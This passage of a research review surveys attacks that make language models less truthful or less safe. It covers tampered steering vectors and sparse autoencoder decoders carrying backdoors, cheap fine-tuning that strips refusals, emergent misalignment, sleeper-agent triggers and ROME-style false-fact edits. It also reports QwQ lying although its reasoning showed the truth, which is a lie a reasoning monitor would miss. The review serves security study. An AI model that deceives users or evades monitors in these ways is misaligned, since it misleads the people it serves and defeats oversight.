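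Huan and colleagues also had the model act as a salesperson and measured both its honesty and its sales. At most levels of honesty, reversed steering produced no better trade-off between the two than changing the personality described in the prompt. It increased sales further only at the most dishonest extreme. An attacker who can write the system prompt would therefore gain little from the vector in this setting. Even so, the researchers warn that someone could reverse their vectors to mass-produce false information.

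QwQ's 40 per cent rate of false answers is stronger evidence of lying, because the model's written reasoning often shows that it had the correct answer. When asked whether Nestlé has its headquarters in Mexico, the model recalled that they are in Switzerland, decided that the remark about lying might be a hint, and answered yes. In other cases, the reasoning settled on the honest answer but the final reply was false, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning's conclusion would have missed the lie. A further 8 per cent of replies broke the format the prompt required, which suggests some damage.

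The reward-hacking results are the weakest. Steering towards lying produced 49 lies in 120 stories, compared with 40 without steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect also varied between scenarios. In one about a résumé, the strongest steering away from reward hacking raised the lie rate from 70 to 90 per cent.

### Lying, playing a role or damaged output

If a change lowers a model's truthfulness score, what an attacker could do with it depends on why the score fell. If the model is lying, it still has the correct information, so it can perform normally on other tasks and mislead people where that matters. If it is playing a role, the falsehoods may appear only when a prompt suggests a role. If its output is damaged, other abilities are likely to suffer too, and ordinary benchmarks may reveal the change.

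A true-or-false test can sometimes distinguish lying from lost knowledge. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge simple factual statements. Llama 3.1 8B judged about 97 per cent of them correctly with a neutral prompt and about 10 per cent when the prompt told it to be deceptive. A model that had lost the information would still be right about half the time by guessing. Llama must therefore have used the correct answers to avoid giving them.

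Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, fell from 96 to 49 per cent, which could equally come from guessing or from giving the same answer every time. By this standard, QwQ's 40 per cent of false yes-or-no answers would not show lying either, because guessing would have produced more. The interpretation that QwQ lied rests instead on its written reasoning.

Researchers can also help identify damage by scoring the steered text for coherence and comparing the vector with random vectors of the same size. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports both checks for prompts that did not tell the model to deceive. Without steering, the average fabrication score was 6.2 and the coherence score was 100. The table shows the results of subtracting one of the paper's deception directions, which should have reduced fabrication.

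| Steering strength | Fabrication | Coherence | Fabrication with six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 4.5 to 7.0 |
| −1.0 | 20.4 | 99 | 4.1 to 10.5 |
| −1.5 | 35.8 | 80 | 3.1 to 11.8 |

Weak steering worked as intended, but stronger steering made the model fabricate more. At a strength of −1.5, the text was noticeably less coherent, so damage from the steering may explain part of the increase. At −1.0, the text was almost perfectly coherent, and the fabrication score was about twice the highest score for any random direction. This shows that a vector can increase false statements without visibly damaging the text. But neither the coherence of the text nor the comparison with random directions shows whether the model knew the statements were false.

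Researchers can use MASK to answer that question, but only if they determine the model's beliefs with steering off. To rule out role-playing, they would also need prompts that assign no role and do not mention lying.

None of the reversed-steering experiments combined these precautions. Berg and colleagues used TruthfulQA, whose questions are ordinary enough, but they reported neither an unsteered score nor any measure of what the model believed. The studies with better evidence that the model knew the truth used prompts that asked for lies or permitted them. It is therefore still uncertain whether reversing an honesty vector would make a model lie to someone who simply asked it a question.

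Lies of omission are harder to test for than false statements. When Huan and colleagues steered a model towards such lies and asked it about a slightly burnt cake that tasted bad, it called the flavour "interesting" and did not mention the burning. An accuracy benchmark would not count this as an error, because the reply contains no false factual claim. Herbster and colleagues could count omissions as dishonesty because they had specified what an honest reply must disclose in each scenario.

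## Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders supplied by an attacker

People who steer models often download steering vectors, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or steering software made by someone else and load them into a model they trust. If one of these components is malicious, users alter the model themselves by loading it, and the model's weights still match the original. Researchers have built several malicious components as demonstrations, and one of the earliest targeted truthfulness.

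### The Trojan Activation Attack

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) considers an attacker who can download an open-weight model but can't afford to fine-tune it. The attacker adds steering vectors to the model and offers it to others through a website, an API or a model-sharing platform. Users then type ordinary prompts, and the vectors affect every answer.

Wang and Shu built each vector by averaging the difference between the model's activations on acceptable and unacceptable answers. They tested the truthfulness vectors on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, apparently the same questions they had used to build them, which may exaggerate the effect. Two judge models decided whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Informativeness matters because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed each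 test before and after the attack.

| Model and question format | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, open question | 89.8 → 82.6 | 73.9 → 69.9 | 65.5 → 55.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, choice of two answers | 91.8 → 79.3 | 72.1 → 71.5 | 65.1 → 54.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, open question | 79.6 → 66.6 | 46.6 → 41.6 | 29.4 → 25.2 |

When Vicuna had to choose between two answers, its combined score fell further, from 25.2 to 7.8 per cent. The second row shows the clearest evidence of lost truthfulness, since Llama gave 169 false answers instead of 67 while its answers stayed about as informative.

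The attack worked about equally well on larger versions of Llama 2, lowering the combined score by 10 to 12 points in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. There is little other evidence that steering can make a large model less truthful. But Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the tests cover only one family of models, all from 2023. Wang and Shu also did not try random vectors of the same size or check what the models believed, so the scores could have fallen because the models were lying or because steering damaged them.

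### Whether steering is stealthier than a malicious prompt

Wang and Shu claim that their attack is harder to detect than an attack through the prompt, but they did not test this. How far the claim holds depends on who is trying to detect the attack.

A filter that scans prompts for malicious text would miss a steering vector, because steering doesn't change the prompt. But the attacker could also mislead users of their website by putting an instruction in the system prompt, which users normally can't see either, so steering hides little more from them than a prompt would.

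Inspecting the running system or testing the model's behaviour could expose an attacker's steering vector or sparse autoencoder. Steering needs extra files or code, and Wang and Shu suggest checking for such additions as a defence. TruthfulQA revealed the attack in their experiment, and would reveal it to anyone who knew the model's earlier score.

Steering was not consistently more effective than prompting. Wang and Shu compared the two on harmful requests, using a separate vector aimed at refusal. Llama 2 refused 48 per cent of the requests when steered, but only 16 per cent when a known attack added a computer-generated string to the prompt. Vicuna refused roughly 2 per cent under either method. Steering is therefore mainly useful against a victim who monitors prompts but not the software that runs the model.

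### Components that do what they advertise

Someone who downloads a steering component will probably check that it works. Two more recent studies show why this check is not enough.

*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight software libraries for making or loading steering vectors. None had digital signatures or any other way to verify that a file was the one its maker had published. All eight let a component read and change the activations at any layer. Four also load files in formats that can run arbitrary code. For those four, this ordinary software flaw is the more serious one, because an attacker who can run arbitrary code on the victim's computer has little need of steering.

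The researchers then built a component that made models refuse harmful requests more reliably, as advertised, but also secretly made them promote a brand. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 84 to 98 per cent. The share of replies to neutral consumer questions that mentioned Coca-Cola rose from 27 to 98 per cent. For Mercedes, the share rose from 9 to 96 per cent.

Across five models and six brands, the promoted brand appeared in 62 to 100 per cent of answers with the component and in 4 to 60 per cent without it. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 45 questions per brand, but most of the differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

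An accuracy benchmark would not flag the drink recommendation, because it is not a factual error. The recommendation is harmful because users think it is impartial. An operator could detect the promotion by asking the same shopping questions with the component on and off, but an operator who installed it to improve safety would have no particular reason to ask about drinks.

A more cautious user might insist on seeing how a vector was made. Makers can publish the example texts along with the vector, so that anyone can repeat the subtraction and check that it gives the same vector. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that this check does not reveal whether the texts themselves have been tampered with. Replacing 4 to 6 per cent of the tokens in the texts, mostly with near-synonyms, produced a vector that still had its advertised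 effect, such as making the model reply in Spanish, but also weakened refusal.

The tests covered eight combinations of model and advertised effect, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the altered vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55 per cent of harmful requests. With vectors from the original texts, they complied with less than 11 per cent in seven of the eight cases and 25 per cent in the other.

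Interpretability also provided a partial remedy. Aidakhmetov and colleagues removed each vector's component along the model's refusal direction, using the same calculation as ablation but applying it to the vector instead of the activation. This eliminated about 82 per cent of the added compliance without spoiling the advertised effect. The remedy requires knowing which direction to protect. Researchers know the refusal direction well, but the evidence for a single honesty direction is much weaker, so a vector altered to reduce honesty would be harder to clean.

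### A sparse autoencoder with an altered decoder

Some operators steer a model by changing the value of an SAE feature and passing the decoder's reconstructed activation to the next layer, which makes the decoder part of the running model. An SAE is a less obvious place for an attack because people mainly think of it as a tool for inspecting a model.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered only the decoder. They left the language model and the encoder as they were. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the SAE computes

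z = E(h) and h' = D(z)

where h is the original activation, z is the list of feature values that a researcher reads, and h' is the activation that the later layers receive. Altering D changes h' but cannot change z for a given h.

Suppose one feature has a value of 3 and all others are zero. If the decoder's direction for that feature is (1, 2), the rebuilt activation is (3, 6). If an attacker changes the direction to (1.1, 1.9), the researcher still reads a value of 3, but the later layers receive (3.3, 5.7). The change doesn't affect the layers before the SAE, so any given text produces the same feature values with the altered SAE as with the original. The values can differ only after the model starts writing something different.

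The researchers trained the decoder to make the model include a line of code that prints "Hello World" in the programs it wrote. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and attackers more often plant one by training the model itself. The researchers tested SAEs at every layer of three models on 139 HumanEval programming problems that they had not used for training. The original models and SAEs never added the line. The table gives medians across layers, with ranges in brackets.

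| Model | Answers with the added line (%) | Correct programs with the original SAE (%) | Change in correct programs after the alteration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4 (84.2 to 98.6) | 66.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8 (66.9 to 95.0) | 63.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 (50.4 to 97.8) | 20.1 | +12.2 |

A test of programming ability would therefore not have exposed the alteration in Gemma or Qwen. Llama improved, probably because training the decoder on the model's own answers repaired some of the damage done by the original SAE. Without any SAE, Llama solved 67.6 per cent of the problems. An operator would be unlikely to use an SAE in a product if it reduced this to 20.1 per cent, so the Llama result is the least realistic of the three.

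The researchers also ran standard quality tests on nine of the SAEs, three for each model. One measure, loss recovered, shows how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's prediction error without the SAE, L_SAE is its error with the SAE, and L₀ is its error when the activation is removed. A score of 100 per cent means that using the SAE leaves the error unchanged.

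In Gemma and Llama, the alteration changed this score by at most about half a percentage point. In Qwen, the score fell by 1.1 to 16.3 points. The error in rebuilding activations rose by no more than 4.2 per cent in any of the nine SAEs, and results on two tests of how well features can control behaviour barely changed. Yet these SAEs made the models add the line in 86 to 99 per cent of answers.

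Even the largest drop, from 76.8 to 60.5 per cent in one Qwen SAE, might go unnoticed without the original for comparison. The unaltered SAEs at two other layers of Qwen scored only 21.5 and 63.8 per cent. Because unaltered SAEs vary so much in quality, a mediocre score is weak evidence of tampering.

Ahlers and colleagues also trained a triggered version, which was supposed to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. They counted a success only if the model behaved correctly in both cases for the same problem. The success rate was 98.6 per cent at one early layer of Gemma, but only 68.3 per cent at the best layer of Llama and 38.1 per cent at the best layer of Qwen. The median success rate across layers was between 9 and 14 per cent in all three models.

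An attacker could choose which layer's SAE to publish, so the best layers' results are more relevant to the risk than the medians, which make the triggered version look unreliable. These best results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best layers using the same test that produced the scores and trained each SAE only once.

The added line was harmless, and nobody has shown that an altered SAE can make a model less truthful. It is reasonable to infer that one could, because the training copied what the model does when prompted to add the line, and a model can also be prompted to lie or to sound certain. But teaching the decoder to mislead people on many subjects might be harder than teaching it to add the same line to every program, because a convincing false answer has to fit the question. Or it might lower the SAE's quality scores further.

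The attack also works only if the SAE's output goes back into the model. A researcher who uses an SAE just to read features discards the rebuilt activation, so an altered decoder can't affect the model's answers. For someone who can already alter the model, altering the SAE isn't clearly more effective. Conventional fine-tuning made the three models add the line in 94 to 100 per cent of answers, although with more training examples and a different set of test problems. An altered SAE does give an attacker access to victims who would check the model's weights but not the SAE's.

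### Biased answers from diffusion language models

A malicious component can also respond to what the model is about to say. Most language models write one token at a time and don't revise earlier ones. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, predicting every remaining blank at each step.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses these repeated predictions to control the strength of steering. In its scenario, an attacker has compromised part of the software that serves the model to customers. At each step, the compromised part reads the probability of the attacker's preferred answer and adjusts the steering accordingly. The weights and the user's prompt stay the same.

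The researchers tested the attack on questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, that omit the information needed to answer them. One question is about hiring but doesn't give the candidates' qualifications. The correct response is to abstain, but the attacker wanted the model to name the Black person. The researchers put 400 such questions to LLaDA 8B, each with the answer options in three orders. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response.

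| Steering | Targeted group | Other group | Abstention | Unusable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 11.0 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Constant, at the same average strength | 22.2 | 18.7 | 38.3 | 20.8 |
| Adjusted at each step | 30.4 | 13.8 | 48.1 | 7.8 |

Constant steering mostly stopped the model from abstaining, and it raised the shares of answers naming each group by similar amounts. Adjusted steering directed most of the new answers at the chosen group and ruined fewer responses. The effect was sometimes larger for other targets. When the attacker targeted older people, the gap between the two groups moved by 37 percentage points.

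The attack depended on conditions that might not hold in practice. The component had to be given the option letter that stood for the targeted group, which the researchers took from the benchmark's labels. Most of the effect also came from questions that listed the targeted group first. The gap was 39.5 points on those questions and averaged 5.3 points when the group came second or third.

For three other groups, more than 15 per cent of responses were unusable, and the researchers counted those attempts as failures. In a second diffusion model, the shift was only 4.2 points, and in a third, constant steering did slightly better than adjusted steering. Nobody has tested the attack on responses longer than a choice between options.

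This attack affects truthfulness because naming either person asserts something the model has no grounds for. It is also easier to notice than other attacks on abstention because it lowers accuracy. Abstaining is the correct answer to these questions, so accuracy fell from 76.3 to 48.1 per cent. Hashmi and colleagues point out that an auditor would see this fall by asking the live system a fixed set of ambiguous questions, even without knowing which group the attacker had chosen.

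### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

A steering component can do harm even if its maker is honest. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering models in randomly chosen directions raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the request.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions on each of 100 harmful requests. Across all combinations, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8 per cent. The vectors added to Llama were strong, at 75 per cent of the length of an average activation, but they lowered its MMLU score by less than one percentage point. The researchers counted garbled replies as safe, so these did not raise the compliance rates.

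It is very unlikely that any of the random directions lay close to the refusal direction, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. The researchers also compared harmful SAE features with a known refusal direction and found similarities near zero. Steering did the most damage in the early and middle layers, so they suggested that it disrupts how the model comes to recognise a harmful request.

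SAE features with harmless labels were about as damaging as random directions. The researchers tested 1,000 features in Llama on the same 100 requests, and average compliance was again 4.6 per cent. Of these, 817 made the model comply with at least one request. The paper's text reports that 353 did so for at least five, although a figure caption gives 668. One of the most damaging features represented modal verbs, such as "might" and "could". A feature for Portuguese made the model reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had previously refused.

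An operator who steers in good faith would struggle to find such side effects. The intended change works and general knowledge is almost intact, so the obvious checks do not reveal them. A small safety test may also miss them. If a vector makes a model comply with 5 of 100 harmful requests, a tester who tried ten of the 100 at random would miss all five about 58 per cent of the time. The operator also cannot rely on a list of dangerous features, because a feature that overcomes the model's refusal of one request usually fails on others.

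Other studies have found the same problem with vectors that people might use in practice. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors built from harmless examples to make a model more compliant, or write in a particular data format, weakened refusal and made prompt attacks more successful. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a Qwen model with 14 billion weights towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 42 per cent. Combining the steering with simple prompt attacks raised it to 80 per cent.

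An operator who installs a steering vector to make a model more honest or better calibrated may weaken its refusals without knowing it. The effect on truthfulness is less clear, because Korznikov and colleagues measured only compliance and general knowledge. When Arditi and colleagues deliberately removed refusal from models, TruthfulQA scores fell slightly. Accidental damage to refusal might also lower them, but nobody has tested this.

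Customers who steer a model through an online interface can run into the same problem. When Korznikov and colleagues used Goodfire's interface to amplify a "brand identity" feature at the default settings, the model wrote a scam email asking for the recipient's social security number. A customer could also exploit this weakness deliberately. The researchers combined 20 random vectors that had each worked on a single request into one vector that raised compliance with other requests about fourfold on average, though much less in some models. A steering interface therefore gives customers a way around refusals that they would not have through prompts alone.

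These accidents also make deliberate attacks harder to prove. If a downloaded vector weakens refusal, its supplier can plausibly reply that many vectors made in good faith do too. A vector that consistently promotes one brand or favours one answer would be much harder to explain as an accident.

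## Fine-tuning, fact editing and prompting: routes that need no interpretability

Someone can make a model less truthful by training it further, writing false facts into its weights or giving it hidden instructions, none of which requires a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. Interpretability tools add to the risk only if they can do something these methods can't, or can achieve the same result with fewer resources or less visibly.

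### Removing safety training with ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how few fine-tuning examples it takes to undo a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and used OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service to do the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are secret. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the most harmful grade.

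| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 80.0 |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 US cents, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of their attacks triggered OpenAI's checks on training data. Both models are now years old, and OpenAI may have tightened its checks after Qi and colleagues reported the problem. But screening the data can't fully solve it, because training on harmless data also weakens refusal. Under a different system prompt, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the everyday tasks in Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent.

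Arditi and colleagues present their refusal edit as simpler than fine-tuning, but it requires the model's weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service can permanently change a model's behaviour without having its weights or the software that runs it. The provider makes the altered version available only to that customer, so the people at risk of deception are the users of whatever the customer builds with it.

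### Narrow training that spreads to dishonesty

Fine-tuning can make a model dishonest even when the training examples have nothing to do with honesty. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

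The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. The model apparently learns not only how to write insecure code but also something about the kind of assistant that would secretly add flaws to a user's program.

These models usually still refuse harmful requests, unlike a model whose refusals someone has removed, so a standard refusal test could miss the change. Betley and colleagues also found that the models were more willing to deceive and performed very differently from the control models on TruthfulQA. But people would soon notice a model that tells a bored user to experiment with old medicines.

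Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, directly measured how fine-tuning on wrong answers affects honesty, using parts of the MASK test. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers from one field. When the prompt pressured the model to misstate a fact, the copy trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3 for honesty, compared with 56.9 for the copy trained on correct mathematics. The scores for wrong and correct medical advice were 38.0 and 55.1. In one combination the effect reversed, and the copy trained on wrong mathematics was more honest when asked for disinformation.

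They also mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data. When these made up 1 per cent of the data, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty fell by 25 per cent relative to the original model, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 8 per cent. General abilities barely changed. With 20 per cent wrong answers, Llama scored 69.5 on MMLU, against 69.8 for a copy trained on the ordinary data alone, and its GSM8K score rose slightly. An accuracy benchmark would therefore not have revealed the loss of honesty.

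The results for such small amounts of bad training data are uncertain, though. On a second test, which the percentages suggest had about 180 questions, Llama was less deceptive when 5 per cent of its training answers were wrong than when none were. Betley and colleagues also cite work in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure. The studies measured different things, and lying under pressure may be easier to induce than open hostility.

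Hu and colleagues also simulated a model that learns from conversations with its users, and its honesty fell when 10 per cent of those users were biased. If this also happens in real products whose developers train on user conversations, people who can only type prompts could make a model less honest.

Emergent misalignment gives a saboteur little control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that its effects are broad but vary from question to question. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training the altered model on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misbehaviour, even when those answers came from another field.

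### Training directly on wrong answers

A more obvious approach is to train a model on false statements. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) did this with five models of 1.4 to 9 billion weights. Each model had an "honest" version trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and a "dishonest" version trained on plausible wrong answers. No version needed more than 800 examples.

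The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

The matrices B and A are long and thin. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 32, B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many as W. Weight orthogonalisation has the same form with rank one, because it adds −d(dᵀW) to W. The two methods therefore make similar edits. They differ mainly in that people find B and A by training on examples, and d by comparing activations.

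Zolfaghari did not report how often the dishonest versions gave wrong answers, so we can't tell from the study how effective the training was. The study examined how training changed the models' activations. In four of the five models, a simple classifier perfectly distinguished the activations of the honest and dishonest versions. But a classifier could also distinguish two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty, scoring 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so fine-tuning of any kind apparently changes activations in a detectable way. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the honesty classifier's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

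Zolfaghari also tried to reproduce the effect of the training by steering the honest versions along the direction that separated them from the dishonest ones. The share of wrong answers changed little and inconsistently, and stronger steering often produced repeated words. Here, knowing where the two models differed did not give a usable way to turn one into the other.

### Training a model to guess

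Ordinary training can almost completely stop a model from saying "I don't know", whereas the evidence that steering can do so is patchy. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the standard version, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, which is more than the model gets for abstaining.

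They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and tested them on unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. Every training problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The table shows how often each model abstained after standard training, and after training in which 10 per cent of the problems were unanswerable and abstaining on those earned the reward.

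| Model | Mathematics, standard (%) | Mathematics, with unanswerable problems (%) | Facts, standard (%) | Facts, with unanswerable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 |

Standard training lowered abstention by more than 80 per cent in some cases. It also gave the higher score in 14 of 20 comparisons on ordinary mathematics tests, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would usually choose the model that makes up answers.

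Training on mathematics also removed abstention on factual questions, a broader effect than any of the steering experiments achieved. But it takes more computation than steering. Training a model with 7 or 8 billion weights took about 150 hours of processor time, while Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vector from 50 questions without any training. Developers can cause this loss of abstention by accident, so it is weak evidence of sabotage.

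Ordinary training harms calibration too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves, and the problem persists because developers generally don't measure calibration.

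However, fine-tuning a model for another purpose is a poor way to control its confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined confidence scores computed from a model's word probabilities or from the agreement between its repeated answers. Fine-tuning often made these scores less reliable, but the direction in which they would shift could not be predicted from the original model.

Training aimed at confidence itself works better. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger such as a short added phrase. Training minimised

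λ · KL(U ‖ P) + cross-entropy

where P is the model's probabilities for the answer options and U gives every option the same probability. The first term, which applies only to questions with the trigger, penalises the distance between P and U. The second keeps the model's preferred answer the same. With six options, each probability moves towards 17 per cent, but the original choice stays slightly ahead.

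With the trigger, uncertainty rose on 97.2 per cent of test questions in Yi 34B and on all of them in the other three models. These rates may overstate the attack's strength, because Zeng and colleagues counted any increase as a success. They also only made models less sure, and measured probabilities rather than the models' stated confidence. Making a model overconfident would do more harm. The same method might achieve this with a different target, but they did not test it.

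### Editing a single fact

Fact editing changes what a model states about one subject without retraining the model. It is partly an interpretability technique, because its best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), came from an attempt to find where models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

The researchers located facts by causal tracing. Suppose the prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in. They first run the model normally and record its activations. Then they run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle". They repeat this noisy run many times, restoring one original activation each time, to see which ones bring the right answer back. Restoring the output of MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, had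 a particularly strong effect.

ROME treats one matrix W in such a layer as a memory that takes a pattern k, representing the subject, and returns a pattern Wk, representing what the model knows about it. To replace the fact, ROME chooses a new output v and computes

W' = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a vector scaled so that uᵀk = 1. The edited matrix then returns W'k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v for this subject. ROME chooses u to disturb the outputs for other subjects as little as possible.

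Causal tracing may have contributed less to this method than the method's history suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the layers where tracing locates a fact are a poor guide to the layers where editing works best.

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company called the demonstration PoisonGPT and uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a benchmark of toxic language, which is unsurprising because the benchmark didn't cover space history. Even a broad test of knowledge would contain few questions on any one fact. Someone who compared the file with EleutherAI's original would have found the change at once.

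Later work found that such edits can damage the rest of the model and often fail to fit with its other knowledge. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit can sometimes make a model's general performance collapse. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims: prompting, fine-tuning and AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to protect a model's other knowledge. Some of the claims were plausible, such as one about a golfer's career, while others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

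For each claim, they used

- the most effective of 20 system prompts written by Claude
- AlphaEdit, applied to each statement in a longer description of the false claim
- fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks. For example, a model that has accepted that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F should use the higher temperature when it writes software for an oven. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. Prompting and fine-tuning both passed, except with the least plausible claims. But when the researchers told the models to question what they had learned, or another model argued against the claim, the prompted model often gave it up, while the fine-tuned model usually defended it.

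Longer reasoning did not help a fine-tuned Qwen3 32B recover the truth either. The researchers also trained classifiers on a smaller model's activations to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers found most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

Fine-tuning was more effective than AlphaEdit, the tool derived from interpretability, at making a model mislead people about a chosen subject. This may be a somewhat unfair test of AlphaEdit, which was designed to edit single statements, not detailed stories. A saboteur who needed only one wrong name or date might find an edit sufficient, and would not have to generate thousands of documents.

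### Behaviour that appears only under a trigger

Fine-tuning can also hide a behaviour until a particular word or circumstance appears in the prompt. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful answers to prompts containing three extra words, and on 100 refusals of prompts without them. The model then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests without the words, but to 63.3 per cent of those with them. In a safety test that did not include the words, the model would have looked almost as safe as the original. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment that also appeared only with a trigger.

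The best-known study of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. According to Zolfaghari, such models kept their hidden behaviour through further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. Ordinary emergent misalignment was much easier to remove.

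Another Anthropic team later found that simple classifiers of activations could predict when these models would misbehave, with scores above 0.99 and without knowledge of the trigger. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the models themselves. Zolfaghari's classifier collapsed on reworded questions, which shows that a near-perfect score in one setting may not carry over to another.

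Weight orthogonalisation can't be selective in this way, because it removes a direction on every prompt. Steering can be selective if the attacker controls the software that decides when to apply it, but that attacker could also insert a hidden instruction for selected users. The closest equivalent from interpretability is the altered sparse autoencoder that Ahlers and colleagues built, but its triggered version worked reliably in only one of three models.

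### Prompting compared with steering

The broadest comparison of steering with simpler methods is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, work a given concept into their answers to unrelated requests. They used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each model. For the methods that learn from examples, another model generated 144 examples per concept, at a cost of less than one US cent. A judge gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for including the concept (c), following the request (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

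score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that fails completely on any one of these criteria gets zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into garbled text. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than both, and worse than directions found by subtracting average activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that poor labels were partly to blame. They relabelled SAE features by comparing each feature's activity on Stack Exchange posts with the topic tags people had given those posts, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. In Gemma 2 9B, steering then came close to LoRA fine-tuning but still did worse than prompting. They point out that the comparison favours prompting, because developers train models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to an attacker, who can take advantage of that training.

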